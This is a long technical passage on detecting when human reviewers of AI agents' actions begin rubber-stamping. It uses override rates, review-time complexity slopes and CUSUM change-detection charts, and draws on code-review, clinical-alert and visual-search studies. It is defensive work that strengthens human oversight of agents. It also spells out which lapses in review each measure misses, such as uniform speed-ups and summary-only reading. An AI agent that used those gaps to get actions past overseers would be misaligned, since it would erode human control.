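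Approvals and change requests don't add up to 100% because GitHub reviewers can also leave a plain comment without approving or requesting changes. Plain comments fell from about 61% of reviews in the first tenth to 52% in the last. Most of the rise in approval therefore came from people who approved where they would once have only commented, and a smaller part from people who would once have requested changes.

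The measured fall in overrides depends on whether plain comments count as overrides. If they all count, the override rate fell from 72% to 58%, or by a fifth. If only change requests count, it fell by half. Neither method is quite right, since a plain comment can be a serious objection, a question or a thank-you. The approval rate also depends on how many times someone reviews the same pull request. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of a third, while one who comments once and then approves has a rate of a half, though both approved the code.

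Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Half of them had 17 reviews or fewer, or about eight in each half of their record, so a single extra approval could move someone's rate by 12 percentage points. The average rise in approval is well established, but these data can't show which individuals changed.

### Habituation or justified trust

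Yu and colleagues observed the override rate but not the agents' error rate, so they had to infer whether *d* had fallen.

The paper's main evidence for habituation is that reviewers commented less as they approved more. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose rate stayed about the same left no fewer than before. But better code would have the same effect, because reviewers who find a problem usually write a comment and withhold approval.

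Reviewers came to approve agents' code more often and people's code less often, which rules out a general increase in leniency. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the time for agents' code and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher. Habituation to agents' code could explain this change, but so could improvement in that code.

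To see whether a single agent had improved, Yu and colleagues looked at people who had reviewed more than one. Their approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for each of three agents (Codex, Copilot and Devin), which suggests that the reviewers changed. Approval fell for a fourth agent, Cursor, but on only ten cases. However, very few people had enough reviews of two agents for a direct comparison, and several agents may have improved at once. The link between approval and experience doesn't settle the question either, because people learn how far to trust an agent by reviewing its work, so justified trust would also grow with experience.

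A second paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), looked for signs of habituation in what reviewers wrote. It used the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews as the first paper, so its finding that approval rose adds no independent support. It reports no clear trend in approval of human-written code, where the first paper reports a decline, which makes the contrast with agents' code a little less striking.

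The new part of the study covers 10,104 inline comments. The researchers measured how varied the vocabulary was, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they suggested a change or asked a question. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were about as specific as before. This pattern is consistent with careful reviewers finding less to object to, but also with reviewers reading only some of the code and commenting properly on that. The median comment was only 11 words long, so the measures may have been too crude to detect a decline.

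Yu and colleagues did find a change with a subtler measure. They used software to convert each comment into numbers representing its meaning, and found that people's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than random reshuffling would produce. The shift may only mean that people had moved to another part of the project. It was also of little practical use. When the researchers used it to guess whether a set of comments came from the later half of a person's record, they scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy, while always guessing "later" scored 0.71.

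*Beyond Lexical Metrics* found that a straight line fitted the rise in approval rate better than a series of abrupt steps, which is its most relevant result for anyone designing an alarm. The difference was 12 points on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and is conventionally strong evidence. But the researchers pooled everyone's reviews before fitting the line. If ten people each jumped from 30% approval to 40%, but each at a different stage of their experience, the pooled rate would climb smoothly by one point per stage. The result therefore shows that reviewers did not all change at the same stage, but not that any one of them changed gradually.

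Together, the two papers make it likely that people spent less effort on each review of an agent's code as they gained experience, but they don't show that people caught a smaller share of the agent's mistakes. Yu and colleagues say the cleanest test would be defects found after code is merged, which their dataset doesn't record.

### Clinical alerts, where overriding is the reflex

Mitchell and colleagues support their override signature with a study from medicine, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Applying it to AI agents takes some care, because in medicine "override" means dismissing the computer's warning. Inattention therefore raises the override rate among clinicians, who click warnings away without reading them, but lowers it among reviewers of AI agents, who click "approve" without reading.

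Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

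The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Ancker and colleagues also did not find that clinicians grew less responsive to new reminders over time, although only six new reminders had enough data to test this. Acceptance of one of them, a flu vaccination reminder, fell after an early peak, but many patients have already had the vaccine by late in the season. In an earlier trial that the paper cites, doctors' response to alerts asking them to recruit patients for research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

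If reviewers of AI agents behave like these clinicians, the number and repetitiveness of the prompts may matter more than how long R7 has been on the job. An analyst should therefore check whether R7 has started receiving more prompts per session, or more that are nearly identical, before blaming a general loss of attention. The clinical study does not show whether the dismissals were mistakes, because Ancker and colleagues did not judge which ones were appropriate. They note that many such dismissals are known to be appropriate. A clinician who keeps dismissing a useless reminder is using good judgement, as is a reviewer who approves a sound action.

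### Why people miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare

Research on visual search suggests that *q* and *d*, which have been treated separately so far, are linked. People looking for weapons in X-rayed bags or tumours in scans miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. If the same holds for people reviewing AI agents, *d* may fall because *q* has fallen.

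The effect can be large. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting tends to reinforce an error when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. An auditor who re-examines R7's approvals is also looking for rare mistakes, and may miss many of the ones R7 missed.

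*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why this happens. When targets were rare, people were about as good at telling them from non-targets, but they required much stronger evidence before reporting one. This lowers both *d* and *f* in the equation.

Here is an example of how this could affect a review log. Suppose R7's suspicion of each action follows a bell curve whose average is two standard deviations higher for wrong actions than for sound ones. R7 overrides any action that seems more suspicious than the average wrong action. R7 therefore overrides 50% of wrong actions and 2.3% of sound ones, so if the agent errs 10% of the time, the override rate is 7%.

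The agent's error rate then falls to 2%. A suspicious-looking action is now more likely to be a false alarm, so R7 should ask for more evidence. If the old cut-off struck the best balance between missed mistakes and needless overrides, Bayes' rule puts the new one higher by

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.98/0.02}{0.90/0.10} = 0.85$$

standard deviations. R7 now catches only 20% of wrong actions and needlessly overrides 0.2% of sound ones, and the override rate is 0.6%. It has fallen by more than 90%, although the agent's errors fell by only 80%. An analyst who knew the agent's error rate and assumed a constant *d* would blame R7 for the difference. Yet R7 examines every action as closely as before, which is not rubber-stamping, and wrong actions that get through have fallen from 5% of the total to 1.6%.

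Reviewers can also miss rare targets for less innocent reasons. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory in which people also have a quitting threshold, the time they will search before deciding that nothing is there. A reviewer who gives up sooner should have shorter review times as well as fewer overrides, so the two measures are more informative together. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. A reviewer who isn't paying attention is much closer to rubber-stamping than one who sensibly requires more evidence before overriding.

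It is uncertain how much of this applies to approval gates. The experiments in the meta-analysis used images, letters and simulated baggage, and most compared targets that appeared half the time with targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

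Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger effect when people learned after each attempt whether they had been right, but reviewers of AI agents seldom find out so quickly and may never learn of a mistake they missed. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people start to count borderline cases as targets once clear ones become scarce. A reviewer who did this would start rejecting actions they would once have approved, so *f* would rise as *q* fell, and the override rate could stay at 5% while the agent improved.

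## Whether review time rises with the complexity of the action

A reviewer who examines actions needs longer for complex ones, so a reviewer whose times don't rise with complexity may be approving by reflex. The complexity slope compares each reviewer's times on simple and complex actions, so it depends much less on the agent's error rate than the override rate does. An override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent is wrong.

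### Fitting the slope

Because whatever slows a review tends to multiply its time, as in the lognormal model, the regression uses logarithms on both sides:

$$\ln T = a + b\,\ln C + \varepsilon$$

Here *T* is active review time in seconds, *C* is the complexity of the action (for now, the number of changed lines), and ε is random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The coefficient *b* is the complexity slope, and *a* sets the overall level.

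Suppose R7's careful reviews have *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 0.6. For a ten-line change, the expected log time is 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.30 = 3.38, or 29 seconds. For 100 lines it is 4.76, or 117 seconds. Reviewing ten times as many lines therefore takes about four times as long, and doubling the lines adds about 52%. The predicted time for each of the two edits to the billing module is about 70 seconds, but R7 spent 102 seconds on the March edit and six seconds on the June edit.

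R7's slope of 0.6 means that R7 reads faster on longer changes, going from about 1,200 lines an hour on a ten-line change to about 3,100 on a 100-line one. A slope of 1 would mean that R7 always reads at the same speed.

Adjusting for complexity matters even if an analyst only wants to know whether reviews are getting shorter. At Meta, lines of code per change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). If the changes in R7's queue grew that much, careful reviews should take about 54% longer. If R7's typical review time stayed the same, a chart of unadjusted times would be flat, even though R7 would be spending 35% less time than the baseline predicts for changes of that size.

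### What the slope adds and what it misses

Suppose R7 starts approving half of all actions in five seconds, whatever their size. The slope is zero for those reviews and still 0.6 for the others, so a line fitted to all of them has a slope of 0.3. In general, if a share *p* of reviews take constant time and the slope for the rest is *b*, the overall slope is (1 − *p*)*b*.

Now suppose R7 reads everything but spends 40% less time on each action. Multiplying each review time by 0.6 subtracts 0.51 from its log, so *a* falls from 2.0 to 1.49 and *b* does not change. The table compares these cases with two others.

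| What R7 does | a | b | Typical time, 10 lines | Typical time, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews as in the baseline | 2.00 | 0.6 | 29 seconds | 117 seconds |
| Takes 40% less time over every review | 1.49 | 0.6 | 18 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Approves half of all actions in five seconds | 1.80 | 0.3 | 12 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Approves everything in five seconds | 1.61 | 0 | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
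| Waits 68 seconds, then approves everything | 4.22 | 0 | 68 seconds | 68 seconds |

The slope can't be used to detect a reviewer who cuts review time by the same proportion on every change, and neither *a* nor *b* shows whether a uniform speed-up comes from skill or haste. It can be used to detect the reviewer in the last row, who might be waiting out a one-minute rule. That reviewer spends exactly the normal time on a typical 40-line change, but the same time on small and large changes. A reviewer who deliberately waited longer over larger changes would still go undetected. An analyst therefore has to check level and slope together.

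The slope has to be measured on the log scale. When every review gets 40% shorter, the difference in review time between a ten-line and a 100-line change shrinks from 88 seconds to 53, but the 100-line change still takes four times as long. Someone who plotted seconds against lines would see a flatter line and might conclude that R7 had stopped responding to complexity.

The coefficient *a* is also a poor summary of the level of review time, because it describes a one-line change, which R7 may rarely see. When half of the approvals are reflexive, the expected time falls by only 18% for a one-line change, but from 68 seconds to 18 for a 40-line change. Replacing ln *C* with ln(*C*/40) fixes this by making *a* describe a 40-line change.

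Halving the slope assumes that R7's reflexive approvals are unrelated to the size of the change. If R7 approves ten-line changes in five seconds but reads 100-line ones properly, the slope between the two rises to about 1.4. If R7 reads the small changes and reflexively approves the large ones, the slope falls to about −0.8. The second habit is more dangerous, and there is some reason to expect it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites four studies that link harder tasks with stronger over-reliance on AI. But in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, most practitioners said they look more closely at riskier requests.

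### How many reviews it takes

The standard error of the estimated slope is approximately

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\text{SD of } \varepsilon}{\text{SD of } \ln C \times \sqrt{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of reviews. If ln *C* has a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the changes in a queue centred on 40 lines have between 15 and 109. With 50 reviews, the standard error is 0.5/√50, or about 0.07. A fall from 0.6 to zero, as in the case of the reviewer who always waits 68 seconds, is then more than eight standard errors and hard to miss.

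A fall to 0.3 is harder to detect than the formula suggests, because review times are much more scattered when careful and reflexive reviews are mixed. For a 40-line change, half of the times cluster around 68 seconds and half around five seconds, 2.6 apart on the log scale. The fitted line runs between the two clusters, so the typical distance from the line grows from 0.5 to about 1.4, and the standard error for 50 reviews grows to about 0.2. If the true slope is 0.3, 95% of estimates will fall between −0.1 and 0.7, so an analyst could easily see no decline. Reducing the standard error to 0.07 again would take more than 400 reviews, or two months of R7's work.

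This behaviour shows up much sooner in the level. The average log time falls by 1.3, which is more than six standard errors after the same 50 reviews. The level is therefore better for detecting reflexive approvals when they start, and the slope mostly helps to explain the drop. An analyst can also separate the two clusters with a mixture model, as before, and fit the slope to the slower one. If that slope is still 0.6, R7 is skipping some reviews and doing the rest as usual.

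### Choosing a measure of complexity

This analysis requires a numeric measure of complexity that can cover shell commands, database queries and multi-step plans as well as code edits. Four measures are easy to get from most logs.

| Measure | What it captures | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | How much there is to read | A long rename is easy, while one line that changes a tax rate may not be |
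| Number of steps | The length of a plan or series of commands | Ten steps that list files need less thought than one that deletes them |
| Systems touched | How much background the reviewer needs | Most actions touch only one, so there is little variation to work with |
| Reversibility | How much a mistake would cost | It has little to do with how hard the action is to understand |

The usual choice for *C* is the number of lines changed, but Adams and colleagues report that simple rules at Meta can flag a change as risky when it is large but trivial, such as the mechanical removal of unused code. Meta therefore has a language model read what the change does, and a high score for review effort is one of the things that prevent automatic approval. A score like that might be a better *C* than a line count, as long as the scoring model stays the same throughout the comparison.

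The number of places a change touches is a plausible measure of how difficult it is to review. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Of the nine factors that distinguished the two groups, the number of directories involved had the most predictive power, and misses were more likely when more directories were involved. However, the study related this number to missed defects, not to review time. The measure also has a narrow range. If the standard deviation of ln *C* is 0.3 instead of 1, the standard error of the slope for 50 reviews is 0.24, which makes the estimate almost useless.

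Reversibility works better as a separate term than as a measure of complexity:

$$\ln T = a + b\,\ln C + c\,R + \varepsilon$$

where *R* is 1 for an action that nobody can undo and 0 otherwise. If *c* were 0.4, R7 would spend 49% longer on an irreversible action than on a reversible one of the same size. A fall in *c* towards zero would mean that R7 no longer slows down for deletions, which may matter more than a fall in *b*. Meta makes a similar separation, scoring the effort a change needs from a reviewer apart from the chance that it will cause an incident.

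A poor measure makes the slope look flatter than it is, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. Suppose the true difficulty of R7's actions has a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and that the recorded size equals the true difficulty plus an unrelated error. The slope shrinks by the factor

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{variance of true difficulty}}{\text{variance of true difficulty} + \text{variance of the error}}$$

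If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, λ is one half and a careful reviewer's estimated slope is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The reviewer who approves half of all actions in five seconds had the same slope, so a low slope is weak evidence of rubber-stamping without a baseline for comparison.

If the complexity measure is equally poor throughout, it flattens the baseline slope too, so this doesn't cause false alarms. But it does make a real change harder to detect. When half of the reviews become reflexive, the slope falls from 0.3 to 0.15 instead of from 0.6 to 0.3, with about the same standard error. A measure that gets worse over time is a greater danger. If the agent starts to produce long mechanical edits in June, line counts become a poorer guide to difficulty, and R7's slope falls even though R7 is reading just as carefully.

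One way to choose among the measures is to ask two colleagues to rank 50 actions by difficulty and use the measure that best matches their rankings. This is safer than using the measure that best predicts review times during the baseline period, which could be the wrong one if R7 was already rubber-stamping then.

### Evidence from code inspection

The best evidence that careful reading takes time comes from code inspection, a formal review in which people read code to find defects. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises the classic studies. In one, by Basili and Perricone, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour but in 0.6% when they read 200. In another, by Russell, the figure was 3.7% at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750.

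By Russell's figures, inspectors found between five and seven errors an hour at every speed, even when they read the code five times faster. If that holds generally, a reviewer who wants to catch the same share of errors in a change ten times as long needs roughly ten times as much time, which is a slope of 1.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) has more recent figures from one organisation. Developers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects in it, while colleagues who inspected code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed can't explain the whole difference, since people often miss their own mistakes. The older studies have a similar weakness, because inspectors may have read faster where the code was cleaner.

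The recommended speed for inspections is about 100 to 200 lines an hour, but inspectors in practice go faster. Those in *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) covered about 630, partly because the count included blank lines and partly because they used checklists to focus on certain parts of the code and read the rest more quickly. R7's invented baseline of 117 seconds for 100 lines is about five times as fast as that, so by the standards of inspection R7 was already skimming in March. A slope of 0.6 would show only that R7 spent more time on larger changes, and that time may still have been far too little.

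None of these studies measured how one reviewer's time changes with the size of the action, so they don't supply a value for *b*. They do show that reviewers who read faster find less per line, and a reviewer who spends the same few seconds on 1,000 lines as on ten is going 100 times as fast.

### What the experiments cited for this signature tested

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers' attention may be waning if review time does not rise with the complexity of the action. They cite two papers by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues, but neither paper tests that idea.

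*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on time pressure. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens, often with a recommendation from an AI that picked the best medicine only 60% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a person followed. In the larger experiment, with 316 people, those who saw the recommendation before answering took an average of 76 seconds per puzzle without an on-screen timer and 41 seconds with one. Their overreliance was 41% without the timer and 59% with it.

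Half of the puzzles were easy and half were hard, so the data could show whether people who overrelied gave hard puzzles less extra time than others did. Swaroop and colleagues did not test this. They only plotted times by difficulty, in an exploratory analysis of which kind of help suits whom. They also designed the easy and hard puzzles to look alike, with a similar number and length of lines. If complexity had been logged in lines, the two kinds would have looked almost the same, and the log could not have been used to check whether review time rose with complexity, even for the most careful participants.

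The paper links speed with overreliance, but its statistics are inconsistent. It reports correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 between response time and overreliance, both with *p*-values below 0.001. With about 138 people, correlations that small would have *p*-values of roughly 0.6 and 0.8. The reported correlations may be some other coefficient.

The second paper, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), is more useful to anyone reading a review log. Its 147 participants solved the same kind of puzzle, and some of the recommendations they received were deliberately wrong, much like seeded errors. A person's answers to two of the puzzles with wrong recommendations predicted with 92% accuracy whether that person was in the more overreliant half of the group. Adding average response time did not improve the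 prediction. The 92% may overstate the method's accuracy, because the predicted overreliance rate covered all questions in the first half of the session, apparently including the planted ones.

Overreliers were quicker on average. In the follow-up experiment, among people who always saw the AI's recommendation first, overreliers took 31 seconds per puzzle and the rest took 44. But response times seem to have varied too much to classify individuals. Both papers compare different people within 20 minutes, whereas a review log would let an analyst compare one reviewer's times over months, which removes much of that variation.

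Swaroop and colleagues mention earlier studies in which people spent more time on decisions they found harder, which supports the first half of the idea. The extra time did not make them more accurate. The second half, that time stops rising with difficulty when people disengage, is a reasonable guess, but these experiments did not test it.

### Reviewers and queues that the slope misjudges

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of each change can have almost any slope. If every summary is three sentences long, the slope will be close to zero. If the summary doubles in length for every tenfold increase in lines, a reviewer who reads each summary attentively and never opens the code will have a slope of about 0.3. This way of working is plausible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, and one described asking an agent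 to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Unless the log records whether the reviewer opened the full change, it can't show whether they read the code or only the summary.

The opposite problem arises with an expert who goes straight to the risky line. A reviewer who knows that only the call to the payment service can do real damage may find and check it in 20 seconds, whether the change has 30 lines or 300. The slope is then flat even though the reviewer did examine the change, at least for that danger. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes research by Porter and colleagues in which the inspectors' expertise was the best predictor of the number of defects found, and changes to the inspection process made hardly any difference.

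The Chromium OS study suggests that a fast reviewer's history with a file can help show whether they are this kind of expert. Reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect in a file they had reviewed often, but less likely if they had done more reviews overall. If R7's review time doesn't rise with complexity, expertise is therefore a more plausible explanation in R7's own billing module than in code R7 has never seen. Measuring complexity by only the lines that touch something sensitive may also show the expert's review time rising, since ten payment calls take longer to check than one.

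Some changes are so large that nobody reads them in full. The regression predicts 20 minutes for 5,000 lines, but inspecting them at 200 lines an hour would take 25 hours. Inspection guidelines limit a session to about two hours, or 200 to 400 lines, because people lose concentration. Beyond some similar size, review time probably stops rising for everyone, so a straight line no longer fits even a careful reviewer's times.

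These changes also have too much influence on the estimate. Suppose R7 reviews 50 ordinary changes with a slope of 0.6 and then approves a 5,000-line change in five seconds. That one approval lowers the slope to about 0.24. A manager should ask about it, but the other 50 reviews were normal. It makes sense to fit the slope only to changes below a few hundred lines and to examine approvals of very large ones individually.

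A queue of near-identical actions also flattens the slope of review time against complexity. If the agent proposes the same rename in 200 files, R7 may study the first three and spend a few seconds on each of the rest, however long the files are. Whether that is careless depends on where the edits came from. Once someone has approved a script that applies a fixed rule, Meta lets the script's changes through without individual review. When a language model writes each edit, Meta checks every one separately because the output can vary. An analyst can do the same by counting a scripted batch as one review and keeping a separate row for each model-written edit. If a model wrote all 200 edits and R7 approved them after looking at only three, R7 rubber-stamped the other 197.

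## How a CUSUM chart detects a change in a reviewer

Comparing R7's reviews in March with those in June only works once someone has a reason to pick those two months. To catch a change as it happens, a team has to check the log after every review, and an ordinary significance test repeated that often gives too many false alarms.

### Why repeated testing goes wrong

Suppose an analyst tracks R7's standardised residuals, written *z*. Each one is the gap between the observed log review time and the regression's prediction, divided by the gap's usual standard deviation of 0.5. After every review, the analyst tests at the 5% level whether the average residual so far differs from zero. If R7 hasn't changed, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten reviews, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. It keeps growing towards 100% because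 every new review adds another test.

A stricter test for each review would help if the analyst knew the number of tests in advance, but monitoring has no planned end. The running average also responds more slowly the longer it runs. After 200 normal reviews, ten reviews one standard deviation below normal lower the average by only 0.05 standard deviations, less than its standard error of 0.07.

Any alarm sensitive enough to be useful will eventually go off by mistake. In a sequential method, the analyst decides how often that may happen and then looks for the rule that detects real changes fastest. The rule's false-alarm run length, or ARL0, is the average number of reviews before an alarm when nothing has changed. Its detection delay is the average number of reviews between a real change and the alarm. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of this field, the statistician E.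 S. Page proposed both measures in 1954, along with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM.

Factories already used control charts, which Walter Shewhart had developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single measurement is extreme, such as three standard deviations from normal. It uses only the latest measurement, so it detects sudden large changes well but small, lasting ones poorly. Page's chart instead adds up evidence from successive measurements.

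### Deriving the chart

To add up evidence, the analyst needs to know how much each review contributes. Assume that the residuals follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is zero before the change and −δ afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio compares how well the two versions explain a residual:

$$\ln\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} = \frac{z^2-(z+\delta)^2}{2} = \delta\left(-z-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

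A positive value is evidence of a change, and a negative value is evidence against one. While R7 reviews normally, the average value is −δ²/2, so a running total of these ratios drifts downwards. After the change, the average is +δ²/2 and the total drifts upwards.

A plain total has a serious flaw. With δ = 1 it falls by about half a point per review, so after 200 normal reviews it is near −100. If R7 then lapsed, it would take about another 200 reviews to climb back to zero. Page's solution was to measure how far the total has risen above its lowest point so far. This is the same as restarting the total whenever it would go below zero. Dividing by δ to simplify the steps gives

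$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) - z(t) - k\bigr), \qquad k = \frac{\delta}{2}$$

and the chart raises an alarm when *S* reaches the threshold, *h*. The allowance, *k*, stops ordinary variation from accumulating. A review has to be at least *k* standard deviations faster than expected to raise the sum.

Restarting at zero also removes the need to guess when the change began. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that the CUSUM always equals the total from the starting date that gives the strongest evidence of a change. The formula finds that date using only the previous sum and the latest residual.

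### Ten reviews by R7

Suppose the team wants to detect a 40% fall in review time. On the log scale that is a fall of 0.51, or about one standard deviation, so δ is 1 and *k* is 0.5. The table uses a threshold of 5, a common choice discussed in the next section. Each of the ten edits has 40 lines, and R7's baseline predicts a review time of 68 seconds for an edit of that length.

| Review | Time | Residual (z) | CUSUM (S) |
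|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 seconds | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 seconds | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 87 seconds | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 seconds | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 45 seconds | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 30 seconds | −1.6 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 43 seconds | −0.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 24 seconds | −2.1 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 37 seconds | −1.2 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 32 seconds | −1.5 | 5.9 |

The second review was faster than expected, but by less than the allowance, so the sum stayed at zero. The fourth review raised the sum by 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. The alarm came at the tenth review.

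Seven fast reviews in a row are unusual, though none of these times is remarkable by itself. The fastest, 24 seconds, is 2.1 standard deviations below normal, and about one careful review in 56 is at least that fast. A Shewhart chart with a limit of three standard deviations would not have flagged any of the seven.

The sum was last at zero after the third review, so the estimated date of the change is after that review. This is the most likely date under the model, but it can easily be wrong. If R7 had spent 96 seconds on the fifth edit instead of 45, the sum would have gone back to zero and the estimated date would have moved to after the fifth review. The sum at the tenth review would then have been 4.8, just short of an alarm.

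Since δ is 1, the sum is also the log-likelihood ratio. The logged reviews are e^5.9, or about 365, times more likely under a one-standard-deviation fall beginning at the fourth review than under no change. This ratio is not the odds that R7 has changed, because it is calculated for the starting date that makes it largest and doesn't account for how rare real changes are.

The reviews after the last zero also exaggerate the size of the change, because an alarm is more likely when chance has made recent reviews especially fast. These reviews average 1.34 standard deviations below normal, which would mean that R7 now takes about half the usual time. An analyst who wants to know how much R7 has sped up should wait for more reviews.

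### What the time chart catches

The allowance *k* determines which changes the chart can detect. If R7 takes 22% less time than normal, the average residual is −0.5, which cancels the allowance, so the sum has no tendency to rise. If the time falls by 60%, the sum rises by an average of 1.3 per review and reaches 5 in about four reviews. A team that wants to detect smaller changes can lower *k*, but it then needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare.

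Xie and colleagues show the effect of the threshold by simulating 500 observations followed by a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. With a threshold of 2, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, the alarm came 60 observations after the shift. With a threshold of 1, a false alarm came at observation 112, long before the shift. These results come from a single run, and the 60-observation delay was lucky, because each observation after so small a shift adds only 0.005 to the CUSUM statistic on average.

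The chart reacts very differently to reflexive approvals. Approving a 40-line edit in five seconds gives a residual of −5.2, which raises the sum from zero to 4.7 in one step. For a 100-line edit, one five-second approval sets off the alarm. The team may want that, but a single batch approval or stray click would also set it off. An analyst can cap residuals at −2.5, so that each review adds at most 2 and an alarm needs at least three reviews. The cap makes the chart slower to detect a reviewer who only occasionally approves by reflex. It also changes the false-alarm run length, so the analyst has to set the threshold again.

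### The override chart

The same derivation works for decisions. Suppose R7 normally overrides 5% of actions and the team wants to detect a fall to 1%. An approval is slightly more likely after the fall than before it, so it adds a little evidence:

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.95} = 0.041$$

An override is five times less likely after the fall, so it takes away a lot:

$$\ln\frac{0.01}{0.05} = -1.61$$

The chart adds these numbers as the decisions come in and restarts at zero as before. One override cancels 39 approvals. If the override rate really has fallen to 1%, the average gain per review is 0.99 × 0.041 − 0.01 × 1.61, or about 0.025. The time chart gains 0.5 per review after a 40% fall in review time, so whether a reviewer approves or overrides provides about a twentieth as much evidence as how long the review takes.

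The difference in speed is smaller than that, though still large, when the two charts have similar false-alarm rates. The override chart accumulates evidence slowly, including misleading evidence, so it can use a lower threshold. With a threshold of 3.25, it has a false-alarm run length of about 950 reviews, close to the time chart's 930 with a threshold of 5. On average it then takes about 110 reviews to detect the fall in overrides, while the time chart takes about ten to detect the fall in review time. At R7's rate of 200 reviews a month, that is more than two weeks' work compared with a day's.

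Starting from zero, the override chart raises an alarm after 79 approvals in a row. It is a more principled version of a streak audit, because a single override lowers the chart's value without erasing a longer record of approvals. But like the override rate, the chart can't show whether the reviewer is lapsing or the agent is improving.

Decisions are much more informative where overrides are common, as they are for Claude Code's plans. If someone's rejection rate fell from 39% to 10%, each decision would add an average of 0.21 to the chart's total, nearly half as much as a review time adds. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Yu and colleagues found a rise in approval of about six percentage points on GitHub. A chart designed to detect that rise would gain less than 0.01 per review, so it would need several hundred reviews by one person, far more than most of those reviewers had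 done.

### The slope chart

The time chart is unlikely to detect the reviewer who waits 68 seconds and then approves everything, but a chart for the complexity slope can. It multiplies each of the same residuals by *x*, the action's log complexity minus the average log complexity. For R7, *x* is ln(*C*/40), which is zero for a 40-line edit, positive for longer edits and negative for shorter ones.

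If the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected residual becomes −*gx*, where *g* = (0.6 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.6. Long edits take less time than the baseline predicts and short ones take more. Working out the log-likelihood ratio as before and dividing by *g* gives

$$U(t) = \max\left(0,\; U(t-1) - x(t)\,z(t) - \frac{g}{2}\,x(t)^2\right)$$

The next table shows how both charts respond to the reviewer who always waits 68 seconds.

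| Edit | Expected time | Residual (z) | Centred log complexity (x) | Step in time chart | Step in slope chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines | 29 seconds | 1.7 | −1.4 | −2.2 | +1.7 |
| 40 lines | 68 seconds | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 160 lines | 155 seconds | −1.7 | 1.4 | +1.2 | +1.7 |

The short and long edits push the time chart in opposite directions, but both raise the slope chart. The average edit leaves the slope chart unchanged because it contains no information about the slope. A threshold of 5 on the log-likelihood scale is 5/0.6, or 8.3, on the slope chart, and five of these short or long edits are enough to reach it.

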